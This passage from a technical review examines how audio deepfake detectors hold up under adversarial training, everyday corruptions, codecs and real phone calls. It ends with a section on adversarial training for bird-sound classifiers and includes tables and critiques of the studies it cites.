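$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \gamma\,L(\theta, x', y).$$

Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.005, α to 0.002 and γ to 0.1, and ran the search for two steps. Because it starts from the original recording, it can change a magnitude by at most 0.004. Magnitudes below 4 kHz do not change. The loss gives the perturbed recording a tenth of the weight of the original, a ratio that produced the best overall accuracy in a trial on a tenth of the data. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, uses only perturbed recordings.

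The search leaves the phase unchanged because attacks on the phase barely affected the detector. Training against phase changes in the high band substantially lowered accuracy on clean speech. Training with this method for 15 epochs took eight days on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 4.5 days for waveform adversarial training and two days for ordinary training.

### Scores on clean, corrupted and attacked speech

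All the adversarially trained versions also used random augmentation. In 90% of cases, the software applied a randomly chosen change, such as a filter or added noise, at a random strength. The table gives F1 scores:

| Training | Clean | 24 corruptions | Waveform attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RawNet3 | 0.861 | 0.720 | 0.134 | 0.202 |
| Random augmentation | 0.968 | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.613 |
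| Augmentation and waveform adversarial training | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| Augmentation and frequency-selective training | 0.974 | 0.885 | 0.910 | 0.924 |

Augmentation accounts for most of the improvement on corrupted speech, with a gain of 0.140 over the plain detector. Frequency-selective training adds another 0.025, mainly by reducing false alarms. Under corruption, it raised accuracy on genuine recordings from 89.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy on fakes only from 82.6% to 83.0%.

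Waveform training lowered the score by 0.042 on corrupted speech and by 0.077 on clean speech. The waveform-trained detector was worse at recognising fakes even without corruption, and corruption lowered its score by 0.073, the smallest drop of the four.

The attacks in the last two columns are extremely faint. The waveform attack, used earlier as a reference for distances, has an SNR of 58.4 dB. If its search starts from the original recording, its two steps change each sample by at most 0.00008, which is less than three times the gap between adjacent levels in 16-bit audio. The frequency attack has an SNR of 68.7 dB, and its column averages the results of attacks on four bands, from 0–8 kHz down to 6–8 kHz.

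### The corruptions that stayed hardest

Aliasing did the most damage. It occurs when software lowers the sampling rate without first removing the frequencies that the new rate cannot represent. At a rate of 8 kHz, for example, a component at 5 kHz reappears at 3 kHz. Raising the rate again does not undo this, so the recording loses its high band and gains false components in the low band. Low-pass filtering, time-stretching and noise also did more damage than most other changes.

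The effects of three of these four manipulations are consistent with a detector that relies on high frequencies. Aliasing and low-pass filtering remove them, and noise easily masks them because speech is usually weak there. Time-stretching does not remove them, so its effect needs another explanation. Time-stretching methods such as the phase vocoder leave artefacts that may hide a synthesiser's traces or resemble them, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

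The average over 24 corruptions also includes many that a listener would barely notice, if at all, such as changes of gain and reversed polarity. More severe corruptions would lower the scores and might change the ranking. The researchers list pitch-shifting among their corruptions but don't include it in their plotted results, so the experiment provides no evidence about robustness to pitch changes.

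File compression barely changed the detection rate. With augmentation and frequency-selective training, the detector recognised 95.6% of fakes after MP3 compression and 96.6% after AAC compression, compared with 96.4% before. But a tenth of the original test recordings were already MP3 files, and the effect of compression depends heavily on the bit rate, which Zhang and colleagues do not give. A traditional phone line is a harder case, because it removes the whole band that frequency-selective training protects.

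### Why waveform training might hurt

Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt most of the features that separate genuine from fake speech, which overburdens the network during training. This is plausible for fake-voice detection in particular, because a synthesiser's traces may be as faint as the perturbation, whereas a spoken word remains recognisable under a lot of noise. If the attack can erase those traces in every training recording, the network learns to ignore them and may have little else to distinguish a good fake from a real voice.

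Their comparison of frequency ranges partly supports this explanation. The table shows the share of genuine and fake recordings that each version recognised:

| Adversarial training on | Clean, genuine | Clean, fake | Waveform attack, genuine | Waveform attack, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (augmentation only) | 97.6% | 94.7% | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Waveform | 94.7% | 82.5% | 87.1% | 12.4% |
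| Magnitudes, 0–8 kHz | 97.7% | 81.8% | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Magnitudes, 2–8 kHz | 98.3% | 89.6% | 97.6% | 73.6% |
| Magnitudes, 4–8 kHz | 97.5% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Magnitudes, 6–8 kHz | 97.1% | 97.4% | 91.2% | 85.0% |

Training on magnitudes across the whole band reduced accuracy on clean fakes about as much as waveform training did, and the drop disappeared as the range narrowed toward high frequencies. Perturbing the low frequencies therefore seems to reduce accuracy in itself. However, a narrower range also leaves fewer values to perturb, so part of the benefit may come from a weaker attack rather than the choice of frequencies.

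The breadth of the perturbation cannot explain why the detector trained on waveform perturbations did so poorly under the waveform attack. It recognised 12.4% of fakes, far fewer than with augmentation alone. The detector trained on whole-band magnitudes still recognised 79.5%, although it had never trained against that attack.

### Signs of a training failure

Adversarial training normally gives at least some protection against the attack it trains on. When it makes a detector much more vulnerable to that attack, the training most likely went wrong. Zhang and colleagues list epsilon and the step size only for the frequency-selective version, so poorly chosen values for the waveform version are one possible cause.

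The small number of steps may also matter. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, varied this number for a fake-voice detector built on Whisper, a speech recogniser. Without adversarial training, the detector's equal error rate was 0.95%. One-step training raised it to 1.02%, while three, five and ten steps lowered it to 0.89%, 0.87% and 0.86%. These differences are small and have no error bars, and Zhang and colleagues' frequency-selective version worked with only two steps.

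The search can also reveal the correct label to the network. Because the search uses that label, it pushes genuine and fake recordings in opposite directions, and the network may learn to recognise the push instead of becoming robust to it. As a precaution, *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* applies every filter in its bank to both classes, so the choice of filter reveals nothing about the label. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a comparable precaution.

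### How strong were the attacks?

The two-step attacks were too weak to establish worst-case accuracy. The waveform attack had an epsilon of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.00004, so a search that starts at the original recording cannot even reach the edge of its ball in two steps. With five steps, accuracy under the waveform attack fell as follows:

| Training | Genuine, two steps | Genuine, five steps | Fake, two steps | Fake, five steps |
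|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RawNet3 | 97.9% | 90.6% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Random augmentation | 74.7% | 34.4% | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| Augmentation and frequency-selective training | 90.2% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

Frequency-selective training kept its lead, but the two-step attacks had overstated its robustness. It gave the most protection in the band used for training. Under five-step attacks on 4–8 kHz, the detector correctly classified 96.2% of genuine recordings and 93.4% of fakes. Under five-step attacks on 0–8 kHz, those figures were 63.8% and 69.4%. A second restart of the attack search changed the results little. These stronger tests did not include the waveform-trained detector.

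The plain detector recognised more genuine recordings under the two-step waveform attack than without it (97.9% against 96.1%), although the attack is supposed to cause errors. Perturbations computed on an entirely different network raised the figure to 100% and cut accuracy on fakes to 17.3%. The plain detector apparently treats many faint disturbances as a sign of genuine speech, perhaps because real recordings tend to contain more background noise than synthetic ones.

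Augmentation alone largely solved this problem, with the detector recognising 91.7% of fakes under the same transferred perturbations. Frequency-selective training raised this to 96.4%. Adversarial training therefore helps much less against attackers who cannot compute gradients on the detector itself.

### What the ablation still supports

Some of the published F1 scores are inconsistent with the accuracies next to them. The plain detector catches 3.5% of fakes under the waveform attack, so its F1 cannot be above 0.07 with fakes as the target class, yet the paper gives 0.134. For training on 6–8 kHz, accuracies of 97.1% and 97.4% on clean speech imply an F1 of about 0.97 on a balanced test, but the paper gives 0.952. This lower figure makes training on 4–8 kHz look clearly better on clean speech, although training on 6–8 kHz gives marginally higher accuracies.

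The ranking under corruption holds despite this problem. The unweighted average of the accuracies on genuine and fake speech is 75.2% for the plain detector, 86.3% with augmentation, 82.7% when adversarial training on the whole waveform is added, and 88.9% when the frequency-selective version is added instead. The large benefit of augmentation is therefore the firmest result, although the augmentations seem to come from the same catalogue of corruptions as the tests.

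The final 2.6 points are less certain, because Zhang and colleagues report one figure for each version and no spread over repeated training runs. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, the standard detector's error on real-world speech had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs that differed only in their random seed, so a difference of two or three points between single runs could easily be partly due to chance.

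The result for waveform training applies to this detector, not to the method in general. The detector had almost no protection inside the norm ball on fakes, so it can't be used to test whether such protection extends to echo or noise.

### Related experiments from 2025 and 2026

There is strong evidence that adversarial attacks defeat undefended detectors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), PGD attacks raised the average equal error rate of detectors that take raw audio to 87%, far worse than guessing. There is much less evidence for the effect of adversarial training on robustness to everyday corruptions, and the closest later experiments use different detectors and perturbations.

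Cui and colleagues compared adversarial training in different frequency bands on Whisper, using five PGD steps on the log-mel spectrogram. They tested on clean speech, with fakes from commercial services absent from the training data. The equal error rate was 1.19% without adversarial training, 1.28% with perturbations at 0–4 kHz, 1.15% across the whole band and 0.91% at 4–8 kHz. High-band training again did best, but whole-band training did no harm. The high band covers only about a quarter of the mel bands, so the weaker-opponent explanation applies here too.

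Cui and colleagues also tested the high-band version under noise, changes of speed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original, and changes of volume by up to 15 dB. On the smaller of two Whisper models, it lowered the error from 3.57% to 2.44%. Augmentation with the same kinds of change raised the error to 4.68% and nearly doubled the error on clean speech, which contradicts the large benefit that Zhang and colleagues found. The augmentation was probably too strong or badly tuned, or the detector had too little freedom to adapt because Whisper's encoder was kept fixed. Cui and colleagues combined the three changes into one score and did not test the whole-band version this way.

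The noise training in the filter study from the previous section is closer to Zhang and colleagues' waveform training. It used perturbations at an SNR of 30 dB on a detector built on the speech network XLS-R. Unlike the waveform training of RawNet3, it did not fail completely, because it protected against filter attacks on speech from the training collection. But it did not help under ordinary channel changes, and errors on phone calls and unfamiliar codecs rose slightly in all five training runs. On unattacked real-world speech, two of the five runs improved.

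Detectors also differ in how much they rely on high frequencies. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) muted one frequency band at a time in mixtures of speech and background sound. For a detector built on XLS-R, muting the band below 0.8 kHz raised the error on fake speech the most, from 21.2% to 32.5%, while muting 7.2–8 kHz raised it only to 22.4%. For a detector built on Whisper, muting 7.2–8 kHz raised the error the most, from 23.2% to 28.4%. Perturbing 4–8 kHz may therefore suit RawNet3 and Whisper better than XLS-R.

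*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) likewise describes three detectors that rely on different cues: a middle frequency band, the integrity of speech sounds, and anomalies in the background. Dynamic-range compression significantly harmed the performance of all three.

In *SONAR*, Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) give nearly the opposite diagnosis to Zhang and colleagues. They argue that detectors fail on unfamiliar fakes because networks favour low frequencies and neglect faint traces in the high ones. They add a second branch with high-pass filters to isolate those traces. The two views are partly compatible, since both groups treat the high band as valuable evidence, but Hidekel and colleagues want detectors to use it more, while Zhang and colleagues want them to use it more safely.

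An adversary can also choose among realistic changes instead of searching a norm ball. In *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026), the group behind the suite of 18 changes, trained a language-model agent to select and combine existing detectors. An opposing program learns which changes cause the most errors and applies them more often. Adding this opponent raised accuracy from 70% to 76% on pitch-shifted speech and from 68% to 77% on time-stretched speech, compared with the same kind of agent trained without one. Opus compression and EnCodec, a neural codec, were still the hardest changes, with accuracy of 72% and 67%. The opponent used the same kinds of change as the test, so the results do not show whether the agent would also improve on unfamiliar ones.

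## Fake-voice detectors under everyday corruptions and phone compression

Phone compression is a particular problem for fake-voice detectors because the traces a synthesiser leaves can be much fainter than the speech itself. A codec uses few bits for details a listener would not miss, so it can erase slight phase errors or irregularities at high frequencies while keeping the speech intelligible.

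Compression can also lead a detector to label genuine speech as fake, because codecs leave artefacts that the detector may mistake for signs of synthesis. Published results conflict on which changes do the most harm, partly because some tests corrupt only the fakes while others corrupt genuine speech as well.

### Ten detectors and one speaker

In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detectors*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) trained ten detectors on WaveFake, which contains about 196 hours of synthetic speech. Six vocoders, which turn spectrograms into waveforms, generated this speech from LJSpeech, a set of recordings of one woman reading aloud. The test recordings came from the same voice and vocoders, and all ten detectors were nearly perfect on clean speech. None had adversarial training, so the results show how everyday changes affect ordinary detectors.

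Five of the detectors were trained only on this dataset. The other five started from pretrained audio networks, including Whisper, HuBERT, Wave2Vec2 and Wave2Vec2BERT. Wave2Vec2BERT was pretrained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled speech. The first version of the study covers 16 corruptions, and the later version covers the 18 described earlier. Most of the results leave out recordings that score below 3 on ViSQOL, the model of perceived quality.

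Most of the detectors tolerated white noise and background sounds. Errors rose considerably at an SNR of 5 dB, although Wave2Vec2BERT remained fairly accurate.

Noise looks more harmful in a test without a quality limit. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025) used SNRs from 35 down to −5 dB and compared fixed pretrained networks with networks fine-tuned on partly noisy speech. Between 10 and 0 dB, fine-tuning lowered the equal error rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. The fixed networks often misclassified noisy genuine speech as noisy fakes. The plain RawNet3 detector in the previous section had the opposite bias, treating faint disturbances as a sign of genuine speech.

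In the tests by Li and colleagues, high-pass filters generally did more damage than low-pass filters, including to Wave2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper. Two detectors with spectral inputs relied on high frequencies and were affected most by low-pass filters. The Whisper result is hard to reconcile with that of Ge and colleagues, whose Whisper-based detector depended most on the band from 7.2 to 8 kHz. The training data probably influence which frequencies a detector uses as much as the pretrained network does.

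An echo delayed by 0.1 seconds lowered the accuracy of Wave2Vec2 to 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at the chosen threshold. HuBERT reached 82.3% and Whisper 90%. ViSQOL scores stayed above 4 for every echo, even at a delay of 0.9 seconds. A listener would hear a distinct repetition at that delay unless it was very faint, so ViSQOL's scores for echoes may be too high.

Pitch-shifting and time-stretching severely degraded the performance of most detectors, including the pretrained ones, even where ViSQOL scores remained high. The stretching left pitch unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest that pitch-shifting distorts fine spectral detail and that stretching disrupts patterns in time. The processing artefacts mentioned in the previous section may also contribute.

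### Why neural codecs are a special case

Compression also made detectors perform much worse, even when the perceived quality of the audio remained high. Li and colleagues tested Opus at 16 to 496 kilobits per second, MP3 at 8 to 40, coarse rounding of the samples, and four neural codecs. The neural codecs reduced performance the most.

A neural codec converts speech into a short sequence of codes, and a decoder network generates a new waveform from those codes. The decoder has much the same function as the vocoder in a speech synthesiser. Genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec is therefore partly synthetic, although the speaker and the words are real.

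*Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (Tseng and Harwath, 2025) measured how five neural speech codecs change sound. All five weakened frequencies above 2 kHz and boosted those below 100 Hz. Like conventional codecs, they also treated a mixture of sounds differently from its separate parts, although higher bit rates generally reduced this error. The paper did not test fake-voice detectors, but its measurements show that a codec can both weaken high-frequency evidence and add distortions.

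### Corrupting only the fakes

A competition in 2025 produced nearly the opposite ranking of corruptions. In *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) had teams submit detectors without access to any of the test recordings. In one task, the organizers processed the fakes in 18 ways and left the genuine recordings unchanged.

The table shows the results of the best team, from the Politecnico di Milano. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of genuine recordings and the share of fake recordings that the detector correctly identifies. The last column gives the approximate share of fakes identified, calculated from the balanced accuracy and the 93% of genuine recordings that the detector correctly identified in this task. The first row comes from a separate task with unprocessed fakes.

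| Processing of the fakes | Balanced accuracy | Fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| FocalCodec (neural) | 95% | 97% |
| Encodec (neural) | 92% | 91% |
| Pitch-shifting | 85% | 77% |
| Time-stretching | 85% | 77% |
| MP3, 16 kbit/s | 83% | 73% |
| SNAC (neural) | 78% | 63% |
| Simulated phone line | 71% | 49% |
| White noise, 15 to 40 dB SNR | 70% | 47% |
| Opus, 16 kbit/s | 69% | 45% |
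| MP3, then AAC, then MP3 | 67% | 41% |

Pitch-shifting and time-stretching barely affected this detector, and two of the neural codecs made fakes easier to recognise. Trapeznikov and colleagues attribute the codec result to the similarity between neural codecs and speech synthesisers. The same reasoning could explain why their results conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Processing that resembles synthesis does not worsen the score if only fakes receive it, but it causes false alarms on genuine speech. This explanation is an inference, because the two studies also used different detectors, training data and severities.

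Noise, Opus and the simulated phone line had the opposite effect on the fakes. They may have hidden the traces left by the synthesisers, and may also have made the fakes resemble some of the genuine recordings, which included phone calls, old radio programmes and digitised cassettes.

More direct evidence of false alarms comes from ASVspoof 5, a large competition for detectors of synthetic speech. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) examines why detectors did much worse on the competition's final test than expected. It reports that one detector had near-perfect accuracy on every type of fake, and that its errors were concentrated in genuine speech that had passed through codecs. It says that only the genuine speech in the test was compressed, but the organisers' overview, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), states that both genuine and fake speech may be compressed.

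Researchers disagree on how to label genuine speech that has passed through a neural codec. Li and colleagues keep the label "genuine". Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, pass genuine speech through Encodec and other networks to create extra fake examples for training. This teaches a detector to recognise parts that many synthesisers share, but the detector could flag every caller as fake if a phone network adopted such a codec.

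### Larger networks, augmentation and speech enhancement

Pretrained speech networks were generally more robust than the other detectors. Li and colleagues attribute this to the scale and variety of the networks' earlier training. To isolate the effect of size, they fine-tuned five versions of Whisper under identical settings. Average accuracy under noise, modification and compression rose with size, but the gains shrank as the networks grew.

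Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Wave2Vec2BERT with four of the hardest corruptions as augmentation: pitch-shifting, time-stretching, Opus and Encodec. Accuracy improved most under compression, but also under modifications such as pitch and tempo changes. Under noise, it became slightly higher and more consistent.

The gain under noise is the clearest evidence of transfer to unfamiliar corruptions, because none of the four training corruptions added noise. That gain was small because the detector already handled noise well. The larger gains under compression and modification partly reflect training on the same operations used in the test.

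Matching the augmentation to the expected codec does not always help. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* reports almost no benefit on ASVspoof 5 from adding Encodec to the training, although Encodec was the hardest codec in the test. Adding white noise, room responses and other simulated distortions, with or without resampling to 8 kHz and back, brought the equal error rate below 5.56%, the best published result for a single detector in the competition. Training on speech from the same source as the test had already halved the error.

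Speech enhancement is a defence that requires no new detector, because a separate program cleans the recording before the detector receives it. In the later version of their study, Li and colleagues found that enhancement improved robustness most against noise, which their detectors already tolerated best, and less against modifications and compression.

An enhancer is designed to keep the speech and remove everything else, but it cannot distinguish faint irregularities that are evidence of forgery from those that are not. It could erase that evidence or add traces of its own to genuine speech. A fair test would therefore report missed fakes and false alarms separately, on both clean and corrupted recordings.

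### Codecs, noise and rooms together

Detectors that worked well on clean recordings no longer outperformed the others when Lysikova and colleagues added noise and reverberation to Russian speech. The team tested nine publicly available detectors on genuine recordings from ten collections and on fakes from 37 synthesisers. They applied each corruption to a sample of 3,000 recordings. The table gives equal error rates for five of the detectors, where guessing would give 50%.

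| Condition | TCM-ADD | Arena-1B | Arena-500M | Wav2Vec 2.0 detector | Res2TCNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.3% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 22.8% | 37.3% |
| MP3 | 18.7% | 19.1% | 17.1% | 27.0% | 32.2% |
| G.711 (A-law) | 27.0% | 33.1% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| AMR | 37.2% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 21.2% | 27.1% |
| Speex, 8 kHz | 42.0% | 14.1% | 14.7% | 27.3% | 30.5% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 44.6% | 36.0% | 29.2% | 33.0% |
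| Reverberation | 45.6% | 48.2% | 31.9% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| Reverberation and noise | 51.1% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 36.5% | 32.4% |
| Reverberation, noise and AMR | 38.5% | 47.8% | 34.9% | 35.2% | 31.9% |

TCM-ADD, which builds on a pretrained speech network, was the best of the nine detectors on clean speech but no better than guessing under combined reverberation and noise. Res2TCNGuard, a small convolutional network, was the worst on clean speech but the best under reverberation and noise, with or without any of the tested codecs applied afterward.

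Res2TCNGuard ranked first but still misclassified about a third of the recordings, too many for it to be useful on bad phone lines. Its error was lower under every corruption than on clean speech, which suggests that it had learned few cues that corruption could remove.

Comparisons between rows are risky, as Lysikova and colleagues caution. Arena-1B made fewer errors after AMR compression than on clean speech, even though AMR usually removes much more information than MP3. This is possibly because compression made the genuine recordings, which came from very different sources, more alike. The error rate of a detector built on the speech network XLS-R rose from 22.1% on clean speech to between 47% and 49% under every codec, including MP3. Such a uniform rise looks more like a fault in the test software than a true sensitivity to compression.

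Ten detectors were nearly perfect on WaveFake's clean test, while the best of nine misclassified 14.3% of clean Russian speech. WaveFake's test uses one familiar speaker and familiar vocoders, so it can measure the effect of a corruption but cannot predict the error on new voices and synthesisers. In the Russian data, all the texts for the fakes came from United Nations documents and the genuine speech came from other collections, so a detector could partly succeed by telling the sources apart.

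In *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025) passed 4,000 recordings, half of them fake, through six codecs for mobile and internet calls, with packet losses of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Without packet loss, the codecs raised the equal error rates of three established detectors by 5.3% on average, presumably in percentage points. Performance generally declined further as packet loss increased.

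Training on compressed speech with missing packets almost removed the loss in performance. For three new detectors that Shi and colleagues designed, adding the codecs changed the average error rate by only 0.003%. But the training included the same six codecs and the same five packet-loss rates as the test. It also used five times as many recordings as the ordinary training, with the same number of passes through the data, which may explain part of the improvement.

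### ASVspoof 5 and later competitions

Competitions have tested detectors on transmitted speech for several years. In the 2021 round of ASVspoof, the organisers sent genuine and fake speech across telephone and internet networks before giving it to the detectors. They provided no new training data for these conditions, so the teams had to prepare for unfamiliar channels (*ASVspoof 2021*, 2021).

Codecs still caused major problems for some entries to ASVspoof 5 in 2024. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports an equal error rate of 1.17% on uncompressed speech for one of them. Its performance dropped severely with Speex at 8 kHz and with MP3 followed by Encodec, and moderately with Opus at 8 kHz and with Encodec alone. Augmentation with simulated distortions helped with codecs in general, but it did not fully cover narrow frequency bands or neural compression.

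By October 2026, the differences between codecs had become fairly small on this test. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports error rates between 2.88% and 3.49% for most of the codec conditions and 4.48% for the most compressed one. Error rates varied more between synthesisers, from 0.48% to 7.74%. Detectors can evidently learn to handle a known set of codecs well, but a fixed public test gives researchers years to adapt to its channels.

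In *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a competition that used longer chains of corruptions. They collected more than 100,000 recordings in Chinese, English, Japanese and Vietnamese, including regional varieties of English and Chinese. Each recording had a 50% chance of compression with Opus, MP3 or AAC, a 20% chance of reverberation and a 10% chance of a telephone band limit. Other possible changes included music, sound effects and dropouts.

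An older detector, trained on data from 2019, had an equal error rate of 42.6%, while the best team achieved 5.10%. The team that had led the English development phase with an error of 1.27% came second in the final, with 5.67%. The corruptions introduced in the final may account for only part of that increase, because the final also introduced new languages and synthesisers, and Luong and colleagues did not publish separate results for each change.

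Luong and colleagues also question their decision to label every processed recording of a real voice "genuine", because severe processing can add artefacts like those of synthetic speech. They caution that messaging services, social media and editing programs may use proprietary processing that their simulation does not reproduce.

### Real phone calls and loudspeakers

Delgado and colleagues at Microsoft tested detectors on real phone calls. Eighty participants played legitimate callers and fraudsters in conversations with call-centre agents. The fraudsters used speech synthesisers of their choice and either fed the sound directly into the phone or played it through a loudspeaker. The calls involved at least 16 types of phone and ten synthesisers.

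For training, Delgado and colleagues sent other recordings through real calls on two phones, which produced about 70,000 examples. They compared these with about 478,000 examples from the augmentation with vocoders and neural codecs. Training on the real calls improved detection more on the test calls, while training on the larger augmented set improved it more on the public collections. A developer who chooses augmentation by its results on public collections could therefore end up with the wrong training data for detecting phone fraud.

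The most accurate detector overall, trained on all the data, had about 318 million parameters. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of genuine calls, it detected 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A network with 3.55 million parameters detected 89.4% of the directly fed fakes. With full training data, this small network was also more accurate than the large ones trained only on ordinary collections. Larger models did better in the Whisper experiment, where the training data stayed the same, but here suitable training recordings mattered more than size.

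All of these detectors performed fairly well on audio sampled at 8 kHz, even though such audio lacks the band above 4 kHz that frequency-selective training protects.

A detector with a low equal error rate can still miss many fakes when false alarms must be rare. On ASVspoof 5, without the Encodec conditions, the large detector had an equal error rate of 3.8%, but at the threshold that falsely flagged 1% of genuine recordings, it missed 33.8% of the fakes. The miss rate at that threshold is more relevant to a bank that receives thousands of genuine calls for every fraudulent one, because it needs a low rate of false alarms.

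Loudspeaker playback was also among the hardest conditions in the competition run by Trapeznikov and colleagues. The team from Milan recognised only about 32% of fakes that the organisers had played aloud and re-recorded, and about 24% when car noise and reverberation were added. However, two of the five leading teams scored better on the full combination than on any single step.

Li and colleagues imitated playback with a network that gives a clean recording the sound of a replayed one. Only RawNet2 lost much accuracy in that test. The detectors had the advantage of a familiar speaker and familiar vocoders, and the network probably also left out some of the distortion that a real loudspeaker, room and microphone add.

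## Bird recordings: adversarial training that helps in the field

Adversarial training improved bird classifiers on unattacked field recordings, although a related method, training against waveform perturbations, made a fake-voice detector worse even on clean speech. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) report higher average scores for two adversarially trained networks across seven test sets in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, a revised version of the birdsong study cited earlier. This is the strongest evidence so far that training with norm-bounded perturbations can help with natural variation in sound, although it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from those perturbations.

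### From single birds to soundscapes

The training data are focal recordings of individual birds from Xeno-Canto, a public collection, and the test data are soundscapes from unattended microphones. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) notes that focal recordings are often directional, while soundscape microphones pick up sound from all sides. *Perch 2.0* (2025), which presents a large animal-sound classifier, includes soundscapes in the tests for choosing the model because of this difference.

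Distance is one part of the shift, because a call gets weaker relative to the background as it travels and tends to lose high frequencies faster than low ones. In *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, Gharibyan and Krishnamachari (2026) played excerpts from 20 species through a loudspeaker and recorded them at distances from 0.3 to 15 metres. BirdNET, a widely used classifier, correctly identified 19 or 20 of the species at every distance up to 7 metres, although the recordings had already lost some high frequencies. At 15 metres it identified 16, or 18 when also given the location.

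This test was easy because the excerpts were silent between calls and the morning was fairly quiet. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari also cite an earlier playback study of three species, in which BirdNET's average recall was 92% up to 50 metres and 35% beyond that.

Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate network for each test set, using only the species that occur in it. The errors therefore cannot come from unfamiliar species, but distance, weather, noise, microphones and overlapping calls all change at once.

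### Attacks on outputs, embeddings and weights

The attacks can change each cell of a standardised log-mel spectrogram by up to a tenth of a standard deviation (epsilon = 0.1). If the standard deviation were 15 dB, the limit would be 1.5 dB. This would allow small differences between microphones and a gain change of 1 dB, which most limits on waveform changes exclude. It would not allow a call that is 10 dB weaker or an echo that fills silent cells.

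The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f_{\theta+v}(x),\,y\right)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,L\left(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),\,f_{\theta+v}(x)\right)\right], \qquad \|v_j\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_j\|.$$

Here x is the spectrogram, y lists the species present, and f gives a score for each species. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered recording. The second, a consistency term, penalises the network if the perturbation δ changes its scores. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

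The vector v perturbs the network's weights instead of the recording. It moves the weights of each layer j in a direction that raises the loss, by at most a fraction γ of their norm. The training update then lowers the loss at the perturbed weights, which favours a flat loss, one that stays low when the weights change slightly.

To save time, Heinrich and colleagues computed δ with a single FGSM step. They compared two targets for this step. In output training, δ raises the classification loss. In embedding training, δ changes the recording's embedding, which here consists of one vector z for each of P regions of the spectrogram. If z′ is the vector after the perturbation, the attack maximises

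$$D = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(1-\max\left(0,\ \cos(z_p, z'_p)\right)\right).$$

D is 0 if every vector keeps its direction, and 1 if every vector turns by at least 90 degrees.

The embedding attack needs no label, so it cannot leak the correct answer to the network. But D is at its minimum at the original recording, so its gradient is zero there and a single step from that point has no gradient to follow. Heinrich and colleagues randomly alter the weights while computing δ, so that the two embeddings differ slightly and the gradient is no longer zero. The direction of the step then depends partly on the random alteration, which may make the attack weak.

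They applied both methods to two networks with the same convolutional layers. ConvNeXt has an ordinary last layer, while AudioProtoPNet compares the embedding with learned prototypes, vectors that represent typical sounds of each species, so an expert can see which sounds led to a label.

### Scores on the seven test sets

The table gives the class mean average precision on unattacked recordings. Larger numbers in the shift column mean that the test recordings differ more from the training recordings, as estimated from Perch 2.0 embeddings.

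| Test set | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, output training | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 10,925 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 9,368 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| NBP | 8,724 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SNE | 7,974 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| SSW | 7,945 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| UHH | 7,692 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
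| HSN | 7,621 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Output training helped most on SSW and on PER, which has a lot of background noise and overlapping calls. It made almost no difference on NBP, where ordinary training already did well, and brought no gain or a slight loss on UHH. Embedding training raised the mean to 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet, but it lowered ConvNeXt's score on HSN from 0.46 to 0.43.

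The gains look less consistent by top-1 accuracy, the share of clips in which the highest-scoring species is present. Output training raised ConvNeXt's accuracy from 50% to 59% on PER but lowered it from 61% to 53% on HSN and from 38% to 33% on UHH. The mean rose by only one point, to 57%. Common species count for more in this measure, so rarer species may account for part of the improvement in average precision.

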